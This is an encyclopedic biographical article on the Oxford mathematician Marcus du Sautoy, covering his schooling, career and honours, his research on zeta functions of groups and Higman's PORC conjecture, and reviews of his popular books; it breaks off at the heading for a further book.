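# Marcus du Sautoy: mathematician, science communicator and writer on AI

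## Education, Oxford career and honours

Marcus du Sautoy (born 26 August 1965) is a British mathematician who uses number theory to study symmetry, and one of Britain's best-known explainers of mathematics. He is a Professor of Mathematics at the University of Oxford, where he succeeded the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins as Simonyi Professor for the Public Understanding of Science in December 2008. He still holds both posts and has written nine books, according to *Marcus du Sautoy*, The Booker Prizes' profile of him as a judge of the 2026 International Booker Prize. The books run from *The Music of the Primes* (2003), on prime numbers, to *Blueprints* (2025), on mathematics and creativity.

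Du Sautoy regards research and communication as parts of the same job. When Oxford announced his appointment to the chair, he said in a statement included in the Science Media Centre's *experts comment on the appointment of Marcus du Sautoy* that he had devoted his working life to both. He argued that people still working at the edge of science make the best case for it, which meant continuing his own research after he took the chair, and he said he intended to do so.

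### School in Henley

Du Sautoy's family moved from London to Oxfordshire when he was very small, and he went to Gillotts School in Henley-on-Thames, a comprehensive (a state school for children of all abilities). In *Marcus du Sautoy* (2008), a recollection for the teachers' magazine Tes, he said that multiplication tables bored him and that he would have failed the eleven-plus, the entrance exam for selective schools. In his second year, a mathematics teacher, Arnold Bailson, called him out after class and told him to find out what the subject was really about. Bailson recommended a puzzle column in *Scientific American* and Frank Land's book *The Language of Mathematics*. Sarah Davison's *Marcus du Sautoy* gives his age at the time as twelve and the New Statesman gives it as thirteen; pupils in the second year of an English secondary school can be either age.

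Land's title appealed to du Sautoy, who wanted to learn languages at the time. He told Brady Haran in *A Chance at Immortality* (2021), an episode of the Numberphile podcast, that he struggled to remember irregular verbs but could rebuild everything in mathematics from first principles. Bailson also recommended *A Mathematician's Apology* by G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge number theorist, whose comparison of the mathematician to a creative artist has stayed with du Sautoy. Years later, du Sautoy asked Bailson why he had picked him out and whether he did the same for everyone. Bailson said he had done it for no one else, and had picked him because he had seen him respond to abstract thought.

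Du Sautoy's school, Gillotts, taught the School Mathematics Project, an experimental syllabus that included set theory, topology and the axioms of group theory. He thinks it probably failed nationally because many of the people teaching it had no mathematics degree and did not understand it, though his own teacher understood it. In 1978 his father got him a ticket to the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a televised series for young people. Christopher Zeeman gave that year's lectures, which were the first in the series on mathematics. Du Sautoy decided that he wanted to be like Zeeman, and in 2006 he gave the lectures himself.

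Gillotts had no sixth form, so he spent his last two school years at King James's College in Henley, which drew about eight hundred pupils from the area's comprehensives. A teacher there advised him to apply for engineering because Oxford mathematics was hard to get into, but he ignored the advice.

### From Wadham to the Simonyi chair

He studied mathematics at Wadham College, Oxford, arriving in 1983, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Marcus du Sautoy*. His school syllabus had already covered the axioms in the first-year lectures, so he spent the year on music and theatre and, as he told Haran, "slightly flunked" it. He recovered well enough in his finals to win a grant for a doctorate (a DPhil at Oxford).

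His supervisor was the group theorist Dan Segal, and his thesis, *Discrete Groups, Analytic Groups and Poincaré Series*, was about counting subgroups. Oxford's library catalogues the thesis under 1989, while some biographical summaries put the doctorate in 1991. The publication record favours 1989 for the work itself. Du Sautoy (1990), *Finitely Generated Groups, p-adic Analytic Groups, and Poincaré Series*, a six-page announcement of results in the same area, reached the American Mathematical Society in June 1989. He signed it from Oxford, but when it appeared in July 1990 his address was Queen Mary and Westfield College in London. It is unclear when Oxford conferred the degree. Oxford graduates can take a degree at a ceremony well after the examination, which might explain the 1991 date, but that is a guess.

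The fullest account of the years that followed is the one he gave Haran, which contains almost no dates. He described a postdoctoral spell at Oxford, a period at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, number theory with John Coates at Cambridge, and a return to Oxford. He did not mention Queen Mary. The Jerusalem stay must have begun before 1994, because he met his wife there and they married that year. His thesis result had gone to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, and people were watching to see what he would do next, but nothing in his research was working. A professor in Jerusalem told him to think of a research career as a sine wave, in which another peak follows the trough.

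Du Sautoy held a University Research Fellowship from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which freed him from most teaching for about ten years. He already held it in Cambridge when he wrote his first newspaper article, for *The Times*, on the Fields Medals for young mathematicians. He places that article before the 1997 film *Good Will Hunting*. He also thanks the Society for the fellowship's support in the preface to du Sautoy and Woodward (2007), a research monograph. Both facts would fit a fellowship from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, though the exact years are uncertain.

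The thousand-word article took du Sautoy a month to write. He worried about what colleagues would think, since Hardy had opened the *Apology* by calling it a melancholy experience for a mathematician to write about mathematics. But staff at the Royal Society, which funded his fellowship, told him it was a very good idea. With the article, he began his second career, as a science communicator, while on a fellowship meant for research.

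He was also a fellow of All Souls, an Oxford college without undergraduates. The college's *Quondam Fellows* lists him as a former fellow since 2004 but omits the year he arrived. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona, whose fellowship there ended in 1996, remembers him as a contemporary and nicknamed him Dr Maths. Du Sautoy had therefore arrived by 1996, and the fellowship overlapped with his Royal Society post. He next held a fellowship at Wadham, and then took up his present one at New College. Gresham College's *Professor Marcus du Sautoy OBE* places him at New College and describes *The Num8er My5teries* (2010) as his latest book, which suggests that he had moved before his next one appeared in 2016.

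The year du Sautoy became Professor of Mathematics is the least certain date here. Biographical summaries often give 1996, without a source. This is possible, because Oxford had decided in 1994–95 to confer the title on distinguished academics without changing their pay or duties, and it would have made him a professor at about thirty. But neither the University's biographies nor New College's *Marcus du Sautoy, OBE* gives a year. He had the title by June 2008, when Tes used it. Oxford announced his Simonyi appointment in October 2008, with a start date of 1 December.

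### Honours for research and for communication

Du Sautoy won the Berwick Prize in 2001 for his research. The London Mathematical Society awards it every two years for the best mathematical work by someone under forty, according to the University of Oxford's *About Marcus*. He received it two years before his first popular book came out, so it did not reflect the fame that his books and television programmes later brought him. His invitation to speak at the 2006 International Congress of Mathematicians, which specialists consider a high distinction, also recognised his research.

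Du Sautoy received several awards for communication after he took the Simonyi chair. In 2009 the Royal Society gave him its Faraday Prize for excellence in communicating science to the British public. In 2010 he received an American award for communicating mathematics from the Joint Policy Board for Mathematics. In 2014 the London Mathematical Society gave him the Zeeman Medal, named after the lecturer he had watched as a boy, for promoting mathematics to the public.

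Two of his honours are hard to classify as being for either research or public engagement. His 2010 OBE (Officer of the Order of the British Empire) was for "services to science", which covers either. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2016. Greene & Heaton's *Marcus du Sautoy elected as Fellow of the Royal Society*, his literary agency's notice, quotes the criterion, "a substantial contribution to the improvement of natural knowledge", which reads as a test of research. However, the Royal Society's *Professor Marcus du Sautoy OBE FRS* lists him under both pure mathematics and public engagement. The election is best counted as mainly a research honour that also took his public engagement into account. He has also served on the Society's panel for research appointments, from 2007 to 2009, and on its machine-learning working group, from November 2015.

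### Groups, primes and the Riemann hypothesis

His research rests on a few simple ideas, the first of which is symmetry. To a mathematician, a symmetry is a move that leaves an object looking as it did before. An equilateral triangle has six: leaving it alone, turning it by 120 or 240 degrees about its centre, and flipping it over about any of the three lines that run from a corner to the middle of the opposite side. Making any two of these moves in succession has the same effect as one of the six, and each move has one that undoes it. The six moves, with the rule for carrying out one after another, form a **group**.

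The order of the moves can matter. If you turn the triangle 120 degrees anticlockwise and then flip it about the vertical line, the corner that started at the top finishes at the bottom right. If you flip it first, that corner finishes at the bottom left.

A **subgroup** is a smaller group inside a group. The three turns form one, if leaving the triangle alone counts as a turn of zero degrees, because a turn followed by a turn is still a turn. The three flips do not, because two different flips in succession make a turn. The subgroup of turns divides the whole group into two pieces of equal size, the turns and the flips. The number of pieces is the subgroup's **index**, here 2. Each flip, together with doing nothing, forms a subgroup of index 3, so there are three of these. The only other subgroups are the whole group (index 1) and the one that contains only doing nothing (index 6).

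The index matters more for infinite groups, because counting moves no longer gives a way to compare sizes. For example, a row of evenly spaced dots that runs forever in both directions has an infinite group of sideways shifts that land dots on dots. The shifts by an even number of places form a subgroup that is also infinite, but its index is 2, since every shift is either even or odd. Shifts by multiples of three form a subgroup of index 3, and so on, with exactly one subgroup for each index. Du Sautoy writes a_n(G) for the number of subgroups of index n in a group G, and his best-known research concerns how those numbers change as n grows.

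The tool that he uses on them comes from the study of primes, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. Every larger whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way; his example, in conversation with Davison, is 105 = 3 × 5 × 7. The **Riemann zeta function** starts out as a sum over all the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the terms shrink fast enough for the total to settle near 1.645. At s = 1 it grows without limit. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler showed that the same function is also a product, with one factor for each prime:

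ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …

The product equals the original sum because of unique factorisation. The factor for a prime p expands into the series 1 + 1/p^s + 1/p^(2s) + …, and multiplying all these series together means picking one term from each in every possible way, then adding the results. Picking 1/3^s, 1/5^s and 1/7^s, and 1 from all the others, gives 1/105^s, and no other choice does. Every whole number therefore appears exactly once, as in the original sum. At s = 2, the factors for the first four primes give 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 × 49/48, or about 1.595, which is already close to the full total.

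In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to all complex values of s (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) except s = 1, including values where the sum does not converge. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points, the first of them near 1/2 + 14.13i. The **Riemann hypothesis** is the statement that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2.

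The positions of those zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their average density. Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up that density to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and for a count up to x it grows no faster than roughly √x times log x. The hypothesis was still open when du Sautoy called it the Holy Grail of mathematics in an account of his research for the University of Oxford. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. In his own work, du Sautoy applies Riemann's method to groups. He encodes a group's subgroup counts in a zeta function and looks there for a regularity that the list of counts does not show.

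## Research on zeta functions of groups

The **zeta function of a group** G has the subgroup counts a_n(G) as its coefficients:

ζ_G(s) = a_1(G) + a_2(G)/2^s + a_3(G)/3^s + a_4(G)/4^s + …

The group of shifts of an infinite row of evenly spaced dots has exactly one subgroup of each index, so every coefficient in its zeta function is 1 and the sum is the Riemann zeta function. Fritz Grunewald, Dan Segal (du Sautoy's supervisor) and Geoff Smith introduced the general definition in *Subgroups of finite index in nilpotent groups* (1988). Most of du Sautoy's research answers questions that the paper left open.

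### From the integer grid to the Heisenberg group

The simplest new case is the grid Z², the group of pairs of whole numbers, added coordinate by coordinate. A subgroup of index 6 occupies every e-th row of the grid, and its points within a row lie d apart, where d × e = 6. The points in the first occupied row above the axis can sit in d different positions relative to those on the axis, and that choice fixes all the other rows. Each divisor d of 6 therefore gives d subgroups, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. By the same argument, a_n, the number of subgroups of index n, is the sum of the divisors of n.

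The zeta function of the grid is ζ(s)ζ(s − 1). The second factor is 1 + 2/2^s + 3/3^s + …, and multiplying it by ζ(s) produces a term in 1/6^s for each way of writing 6 as a product, with the coefficients 1, 2, 3 and 6 again. The formula also shows how fast the number of subgroups grows. Du Sautoy and Grunewald note in *Analytic properties of zeta functions and subgroup growth* (*Annals of Mathematics*, 2000) that the number of subgroups of index up to N grows like (π²/12)N². For N = 100 this is about 8,225, and the true total is 8,299.

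The grid is commutative, meaning that the order of addition makes no difference. The first non-commutative example was the Heisenberg group, which consists of the 3 × 3 matrices with 1s on the diagonal, 0s below it and whole numbers above it. When two of these matrices are multiplied, the entries next to the diagonal add, but the top-right entry gains an extra term that depends on the order. The commutator of two elements is the element that accounts for the difference between their products in the two orders. In the Heisenberg group, every commutator has 0s next to the diagonal and therefore commutes with every element, so taking a commutator again gives the identity. A group is **nilpotent** if repeated commutators always reach the identity within a fixed number of steps. The smallest such number is its class, which is 1 for the grid and 2 for the Heisenberg group.

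Grunewald, Segal and Smith worked out the Heisenberg group's zeta function, according to the survey *Zeta functions of groups and rings* (2014):

ζ(s) ζ(s − 1) ζ(2s − 2) ζ(2s − 3) / ζ(3s − 3)

It gives 19 subgroups of index 4, compared with 7 for the grid, and a direct count explains the difference. Ignoring the corner entry maps each matrix to a point of the grid. Seven of the subgroups contain every corner matrix, and each maps onto a different grid subgroup of index 4. The other twelve contain half of the corner matrices and map onto the three grid subgroups of index 2, four onto each.

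The zeta function of a nilpotent group is a product with one factor for each prime p, like Euler's product, and the factor for p is built from the numbers of subgroups of index 1, p, p² and so on. Grunewald, Segal and Smith proved that if the group is also torsion-free (no element except the identity has a positive power equal to the identity), each factor is a ratio of two polynomials in p^(−s), or a rational function. The counts for each prime therefore follow a fixed recurrence, so finitely many of them determine the rest.

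### Rationality and growth

In his thesis work, du Sautoy extended the rationality result to the subgroup counts of another class of groups, the compact p-adic analytic groups. The p-adic integers are a number system in which two whole numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. The elements of a p-adic analytic group have p-adic coordinates, and multiplication follows convergent power series in those coordinates. As the survey *Some aspects of profinite group theory* explains, du Sautoy proved his result by reducing the theory of these groups to model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sets a formula can describe. Jan Denef and Lou van den Dries had already developed model theory for p-adic power series.

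Rationality concerns one prime at a time. It does not reveal how the factors change from one prime to the next, and without that nobody could say how fast the subgroup counts of a general nilpotent group grow. Du Sautoy and Grunewald settled the question of growth. For every infinite, finitely generated nilpotent group (one in which finitely many elements produce all the others), they proved that the number of subgroups of index up to N approaches

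c · N^α · (log N)^b

where c is a constant, α is a rational number and b is a whole number, possibly zero. The grid has α = 2 and b = 0. The Heisenberg group has α = 2 and b = 1, and its constant is about 1.13; Smith had already found this in his own thesis. Whether α is always rational had been one of the main open problems in the subject.

The exponent α marks the edge of the region where the zeta function converges, and standard theorems convert the function's behaviour at that edge into a growth rate. These theorems require the function to extend slightly past the edge, which a product of rational factors may not do. As an example, du Sautoy and Grunewald give the product over all primes of 1 + p^(−1−s)/(1 − p^(−s)), which converges when the real part of s is positive and cannot be extended any further. To show that the zeta functions of nilpotent groups do extend, they wrote each prime's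 factor as an integral over p-adic numbers and broke it into finitely many pieces. Each piece is a fixed rational function of p and p^(−s), multiplied by the number of solutions modulo p of a system of polynomial equations. Existing estimates of these solution counts were good enough to extend the function past the edge.

Most zeta functions of nilpotent groups can be extended only modestly, because they have a natural boundary, a line that no extension can cross. The Heisenberg zeta function is an exception and extends to the whole complex plane. Du Sautoy has studied these boundaries repeatedly, most recently in a 2018 paper on products that come from elliptic curves, listed on his University of Oxford page, *Prof. Marcus Du Sautoy FRS*.

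### The group with an elliptic curve inside it

The Heisenberg group has one formula that covers every prime. If the matrix entries come instead from a quadratic number field (the rationals with a square root added), the factor for a prime p that counts normal subgroups, those the group can be divided by, depends on how p factorises in that field. A short list of formulas still covers all the primes. Grunewald, Segal and Smith thought it plausible that a finite list would always be enough. Du Sautoy's theorem with Grunewald gave reason for doubt, because the number of solutions of polynomial equations modulo p can vary wildly with p. But for the equations that arise from groups, the number of solutions might always have varied in a simple way.

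Du Sautoy found a group for which they are not, and published it in *A nilpotent group and its elliptic curve* (2001). The group has nilpotency class 2 and nine generators, x1 to x6 and y1 to y3. This table gives the commutator of each of x1, x2, x3 with each of x4, x5, x6; all other pairs of generators commute.

| | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | y3 | y1 | y2 |
| x2 | y1 | y3 | 1 |
| x3 | y2 | 1 | y1 |

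Treating the y's as ordinary variables and replacing each 1 with 0 gives a matrix whose determinant is y1·y3² − y1³ − y2²·y3. Setting this determinant equal to zero, with y3 = 1, y1 = −x and y2 = y, gives the curve y² = x³ − x. This is an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve that number theorists have studied intensively.

The group's zeta function depends on the number of solutions of y² = x³ − x modulo a prime p. If p leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, there are p solutions. If it leaves remainder 1, there are p − 2a, where p = a² + b² and a rule fixes the sign of a. For example, there are 7 solutions modulo 5, 7 modulo 7, 7 modulo 13 and 15 modulo 17. No finite list of formulas in p gives every value of a, and du Sautoy proved that no such list gives all the zeta function's factors, whether one counts all subgroups or only the normal ones.

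### Higman's PORC conjecture

Du Sautoy also used zeta functions to count groups themselves. In *Counting p-groups and nilpotent groups* (2000), he studied the number of finite nilpotent groups of each size, with fixed limits on their class and number of generators. The zeta function with these numbers as coefficients is a product of the same kind of p-adic integrals. The number of these groups of size at most N therefore grows in the same way, as a constant times N^α (log N)^b with α rational.

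The same paper linked zeta functions to an older conjecture about groups of order p^n, meaning groups with p^n elements. Graham Higman conjectured in 1960 that for each fixed n the number of such groups, counting groups with the same structure once, is **polynomial on residue classes**, or PORC. This means that there is some modulus N such that one polynomial in p gives the answer for all primes with the same remainder on division by N. For example, when p is greater than 3 the number of groups of order p^5 is

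2p + 61 + 2·gcd(p − 1, 3) + gcd(p − 1, 4)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The last two terms depend only on the remainder of p on division by 12. The formula gives 77 groups for p = 5 and 83 for p = 7.

Higman proved that the number of groups of order p^n is at most some polynomial in p, and that his PORC conjecture holds for a large family of groups close to commutative (Vaughan-Lee, 2018, *Graham Higman's PORC theorem*). Evseev (2007) enlarged this family in *Higman's PORC conjecture for a family of groups* and noted that the full conjecture was known up to n = 7.

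Du Sautoy and Vaughan-Lee (2011), in *Non-PORC behaviour of a class of descendant p-groups*, which the *Journal of Algebra* published in 2012, came closest to a counterexample. They took a finite version of the elliptic-curve group, with p^9 elements, and counted its immediate descendants of order p^10. These are the groups with one more layer of commutators that turn back into the original when one divides that layer out. If p leaves remainder 1 on division by 12, the number of descendants in which every element's p-th power is the identity (groups of exponent p) takes one of two values:

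- (p − 1)²/36 + (p − 1)/3 + 4, if the equations y² = x³ − x and x⁴ + 6x² − 3 = 0 have a common solution modulo p;
- (p + 1)²/4 + 3, if they do not.

The group has 124 of these descendants for p = 61, where there is a common solution, and 1,372 for p = 73, where there is none. Du Sautoy and Vaughan-Lee proved that no choice of remainder guarantees a common solution, even with a modulus larger than 12, so the number of descendants is not PORC.

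Stanojkovski and Voll (2019) explained the jump geometrically in *Hessian matrices, automorphisms of p-groups, and torsion points of elliptic curves*. The number of symmetries of the original group is a fixed expression in p times the number of flex points of the curve modulo p, which are the points where the tangent line meets the curve with multiplicity three. For primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 12, there are either nine flex points or one, including the point at infinity. Two candidate descendants are the same group if a symmetry carries one to the other, so having nine times as many symmetries leaves about a ninth as many distinct descendants.

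None of this refutes Higman's conjecture, which concerns the total number of groups of order p^10. Those groups descend from many parents, and irregular contributions from several parents could cancel. Du Sautoy and Vaughan-Lee thought it likely that other groups of order p^9 also had irregular counts. Such cancellation does occur at order p^9. Seungjai Lee found a group of order p^8 whose number of immediate descendants of order p^9 is not PORC, because it depends on how many roots x³ − 2 has modulo p; Lee (2020) returns to it in *Zeta functions of F_p-Lie algebras and finite p-groups*. Yet Vaughan-Lee (2017) proved in *The class three groups of order p^9 with exponent p* that the total number of such groups is PORC.

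The conjecture is still open. *The number of groups of cubefree order* (2026), from August, treats it as a conjecture, and so do du Sautoy and Lee (2026), in *Non-PORC ideal counting in two-generator free nilpotent Lie rings*, a paper dated 26 November. What du Sautoy and Lee did settle is a related conjecture from 1988. It concerns free nilpotent groups, whose generators satisfy no relations except those that the class forces on them. Grunewald, Segal and Smith had conjectured that for each of these groups a single formula counts the normal subgroups at every prime larger than the class. Du Sautoy had asserted in 2000, and again in 2003, that this was true for two generators. He and Lee showed that it fails for two generators and class 8. The number of normal subgroups of index p^13 is, for all large enough p,

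a polynomial in p + p^17 (p² − 1)(2p − 1) N_p

where N_p is the number of roots of 4z³ − 10z² − 6z + 9 modulo p. The cubic has no root modulo 5 and one modulo 11, at z = 2. Whatever modulus m one picks, there are infinitely many primes with remainder 1 for which N_p is 0, and infinitely many for which it is 3, so no system of remainders can predict it.

The same cubic appears in du Sautoy and Lee's count of a family of groups of order p^13. For large p, the number of groups in the family is p³ + 6p² + 52p + 175 + 2N_p, which is not PORC. As in 2012, this does not disprove Higman's conjecture, because the family includes only some of the groups of that order. Du Sautoy and Lee also withdrew a claim from their 2022 preprint, *Uniformity in Higher class Free Lie algebras*, where a wrong bracket had produced a false irregularity in class 6. They say they used ChatGPT 6.2 Astra to develop mathematical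 arguments, carry out calculations and run verification programs.

### Functional equations and the quasi-split paper

Du Sautoy's other paper of November 2026 returns to his 1996 work with Alexander Lubotzky on functional equations. The grid's factor at p is 1/((1 − p^(−s))(1 − p^(1−s))). Replacing p by 1/p gives the same expression multiplied by p^(1−2s). A symmetry of this kind is called a **functional equation**. Many zeta functions of groups have one at almost every prime, but some do not. Berman and Klopsch constructed a group of class 4 that has none at any prime above 3 in *A nilpotent group without local functional equations for pro-isomorphic subgroups* (2014).

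Berman and Klopsch, like du Sautoy and Lubotzky in their 1996 paper, counted only the subgroups that have the same finite quotients as the whole group. This can be done with an integral over the group's symmetries, which form a group of matrices. Du Sautoy and Lubotzky assumed that the main part of this matrix group, its reductive part, was split. Roughly, this means that a largest possible family of commuting, diagonalisable matrices in it can be made diagonal without introducing new numbers. The condition can fail for rotations of the plane. Their eigenvalues have the form a ± bi, so they can be made diagonal only if −1 has a square root. For odd p, the p-adic numbers contain such a root only when p is one more than a multiple of 4.

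Du Sautoy (2026), in *Zeta functions of quasi-split reductive algebraic groups over local fields*, weakens the condition "split" to "quasi-split". The weaker condition applies much more widely, because every connected reductive group over the rationals is quasi-split at all but finitely many primes. He proves that, for any such group, a finite list of rational functions gives the zeta function at almost all primes, and that each satisfies a functional equation under a further geometric condition. His examples include groups of unitary type, which preserve a form built from a quadratic extension. Their formula depends on whether the prime splits in that extension.

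The further condition is necessary in some form, as a small example shows. Take pairs (t, u) of non-zero p-adic numbers, and let each pair act as the diagonal matrix with entries t, t²u³ and tu. With Y = p^(−s), the zeta function is

(1 + 2Y⁴)/(1 − Y⁴)²

Inverting Y reverses the numerator's coefficients from 1, 2 to 2, 1, and multiplying by a power of Y cannot restore their order. So no functional equation holds for every reductive group and every way of representing it by matrices. This group is split, so the new generality did not cause the failure. Mark Berman had published other counterexamples in 2011.

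Du Sautoy also corrects a factor in the 1996 paper. The factor appears in a construction that adds an element z to a space of dimension D and makes the product of any two vectors a multiple of z. It counts the subrings with the same image in the space. The 1996 paper gave it an exponent that depended on D, but the exponent should be 2 in every dimension.

He checks the correction in the smallest case, D = 1. The ring consists of combinations of x and z with p-adic integer coefficients, where x² = z and all other products of x and z are zero. A subring with the same structure as the whole ring must contain, up to a unit factor, some p^m·x + uz. The square of this element is p^(2m)·z, and the multiples of z in the subring must be exactly the multiples of this square. Changing u by a multiple of p^(2m) gives the same subring, so each m gives p^(2m) subrings, each of index p^m × p^(2m) = p^(3m).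 For p = 2 and m = 1, there are four subrings of index 8, where the 1996 exponent would give two. They are generated by 4z together with 2x, 2x + z, 2x + 2z or 2x + 3z.

Du Sautoy's new examples are rings like this one, not nilpotent groups. The usual way to get a nilpotent group from a ring needs a product that changes sign when its factors are swapped, as a commutator does, and the products in these rings do not. In his orthogonal examples, the order of the factors makes no difference, so every commutator is zero. In the unitary examples, taking commutators changes the symmetry group to one that is split. The theorem would apply to a nilpotent group with a non-split symmetry group, but the paper does not construct one.

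## Books, broadcasts and the Simonyi Professorship

Du Sautoy's research helped qualify him for the Simonyi Professorship. The University of Oxford's *The Oxford Simonyi Professor for the Public Understanding of Science* includes the manifesto that Charles Simonyi, the computer scientist who endowed the chair, wrote in May 1995. Simonyi wanted a scholar who had made original contributions to a field and could explain it to the public, not someone who studied what the public thinks of science. He also ruled out the "populariser", who in his view cares mainly about the size of the audience, drifts away from scholarship and sometimes gives people a patronising or exaggerated picture.

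Simonyi used "public" to mean the largest possible audience, provided that it included people with the power to spread or oppose ideas, such as journalists, politicians, artists and scholars in the humanities. The holder of the professorship had to be candid about the limits of knowledge and label speculation as such. Simonyi preferred fields that work by manipulating symbols, such as mathematics, because he thought the symbols that made them powerful also cut them off from everyone else.

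### Dawkins and du Sautoy in the chair

The first Simonyi Professor, Richard Dawkins, gave his view of the task in a televised lecture in November 1996. The printed version, *Science and the X-files* (Dawkins, 1997), describes a letter from a clarinet teacher whose only memory of school science was a long study of the Bunsen burner. He argued that people can enjoy Mozart without playing an instrument, so schools could teach pupils who will never practise science to appreciate it. He also attacked astrologers and television psychics for exploiting an appetite for mystery that science could satisfy better.

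In a 2004 article for the online magazine Plus, du Sautoy wrote that few people would have the patience to learn the piano if they never got to hear Rachmaninov, yet schools teach the scales of mathematics and none of the music. He later proposed to the British government that pupils take two exams, "maths language" and "maths literature", as they do in English. He described the proposal in Parrucchiere di Russell's *L'intervista originale a Marcus du Sautoy* (2019), an interview by a teacher who works in a prison in Siena.

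The two men handled religion differently. Dawkins called it a "mind virus", as Wood recalled in a 2004 profile for *Times Higher Education*. He left the chair partly to spend more time arguing against it, according to The Independent's *A head 4 figures*. Du Sautoy, also an atheist, said in 2008 that his focus would be "very much on the science and less on religion". In a diary for The Spectator (2008), written in the week of the announcement, he sympathised with Dawkins because the Intelligent Design movement was attacking Dawkins's science, evolutionary biology. He thought mathematicians had less to fear, since nobody can dispute Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. When interviewers asked whether he believed in God, he named Arsène Wenger, then manager of Arsenal football club. He told The Independent that he would leave the debate about religion to others, and he treated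 school mathematics as the urgent problem.

### *The Music of the Primes*

Du Sautoy had published two popular books before he took the chair. The first, *The Music of the Primes* (2003), is about the Riemann hypothesis and the mathematicians who tried to prove it. It has appeared in ten languages and won prizes in Italy and Germany. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in a review of du Sautoy's next book that about half the Cambridge applicants he interviewed in December 2007 claimed to have read *The Music of the Primes*.

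The title refers to the book's main analogy, which du Sautoy also sets out in the Plus article. He describes Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number as a game with dice. Each die has one face marked "prime" and the rest blank. Primes thin out as numbers grow, so the dice for larger numbers have more faces. Gauss's estimate is the number of primes the dice would produce if they landed on their prime faces exactly as often as the odds predict. On a graph, the estimate is a smooth curve, while the true count is a staircase that goes up one step at each prime.

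He then turns to musical instruments. A tuning fork playing an A makes a smooth wave. A violin playing the same note makes a jagged one, because its string also sounds higher, quieter notes called harmonics, whose waves add to the smooth one. Riemann found waves that do the same for the primes. Adding all of them to Gauss's curve turns it into the exact staircase.

Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function provides one of these waves. Du Sautoy pictures the function as a landscape above a map of the complex numbers, with the zeros at sea level. A zero's north-south position (its imaginary part) sets the frequency of its wave, and its east-west position (its real part) sets how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part c adds an error that grows like N^c in the count of primes up to N. When N becomes 10,000 times larger, N^(1/2) becomes 100 times larger but N^(3/4) becomes 1,000 times larger.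 A zero with real part 3/4 would therefore eventually drown out all those with real part 1/2, like a tuba that gets louder until nobody can hear the orchestra. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, so no wave outgrows the others.

This faithfully describes how the zeros control the primes, but some details are imprecise. Du Sautoy gives six faces to the dice for numbers around 1,000, but they should have seven, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. Six fits the average over the first thousand numbers, of which 168 are prime. He also writes that the error never exceeds the square root of N if the hypothesis is true, but the standard bound has an extra factor of log N.

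Stacy Langton, a mathematician at the University of San Diego, wrote a scathing review for the Mathematical Association of America. Langton thought that the subject was beyond the general reader and that du Sautoy offered only "the illusion of understanding". Du Sautoy presents Euler's product formula without showing how it follows from the factorisation of whole numbers. As far as Langton could tell, du Sautoy never mentions that this factorisation is unique, which is why the formula works. He also doesn't explain that the height of the landscape is the absolute value of the function.

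Langton also found a historical error. In the book, Gauss imagines Nature tossing a weighted coin to decide which numbers are prime. Du Sautoy cites an 1849 letter by Gauss, but the letter contains nothing about coins or probability. Harald Cramér developed the random model of the primes in the 1930s. The Plus article, which uses dice instead, makes the same false attribution to Gauss. This error is worse than the missing absolute value because a general reader cannot tell that the scene is invented.

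James Case was kinder in *Bringing the Riemann Zeta Function to the World's Attention* (SIAM News, 2004). He called the story "remarkable" and the early chapters "aggressively nontechnical", but wished for a few more details. He also noticed an unsupported claim that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, there must be an efficient way to factorise large numbers. Mathematicians had instead shown that a generalised form of the hypothesis gives a fast test of whether a number is prime, and such a test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors.

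Gowers (2008) reported in *The book of the week* that many professional mathematicians had mixed feelings about the book. They were glad that du Sautoy was promoting the subject but were not always convinced by how he did it. Gowers thought the analogies did not really explain the essence of the problem, though some readers may have believed they did. Langton's main complaint was the same, but less politely worded. When the teacher in Siena said that du Sautoy's documentary on primes was too hard for prisoners, du Sautoy replied that "you don't have to understand everything" and that it can be good just to get a feel for a story. This is a fair answer for readers who know which parts they have missed, but Langton and Gowers were worried about readers who do not realise they have missed anything.

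### *Finding Moonshine*

Gowers thought *Finding Moonshine* (2008) "a more truthful book". Its subject is symmetry. A writer can define a group accurately for someone with no university mathematics, which is much harder to do for the zeta function. Du Sautoy combines the mathematics with a history of group theory and an account of a year in his own working life. He is stuck on Higman's PORC conjecture, which Gowers considered far more typical of what mathematicians work on than the Riemann hypothesis, because hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it.

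The history leads up to the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Most of them belong to regular families, but 26 do not, and the largest of these is called the Monster. The smallest space on which it can act as a group of symmetries without leaving everything fixed has 196,883 dimensions. In 1978 John McKay noticed that the next number, 196,884, appears as a coefficient in a function from number theory that seemed unrelated to the Monster. Mathematicians called the connection "moonshine" because it sounded absurd.

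Gowers praised the book's explanations of groups and symmetry, but he thought that du Sautoy stretched the theme too far, for example to the "mirror neurons" that let babies imitate their parents. He was also not persuaded that Bach's Goldberg Variations are too symmetrical to enjoy. The novelist Simon Ings (2008), in *Finding Moonshine, By Marcus Du Sautoy*, found the book very effective, but wrote that du Sautoy puts clarity "a long way above precision" and describes older work in terms of symmetry when its relevance to symmetry emerged only later. A year later Gowers gave the annual Simonyi Lecture in Oxford, at du Sautoy's invitation.

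### *What We Cannot Know*

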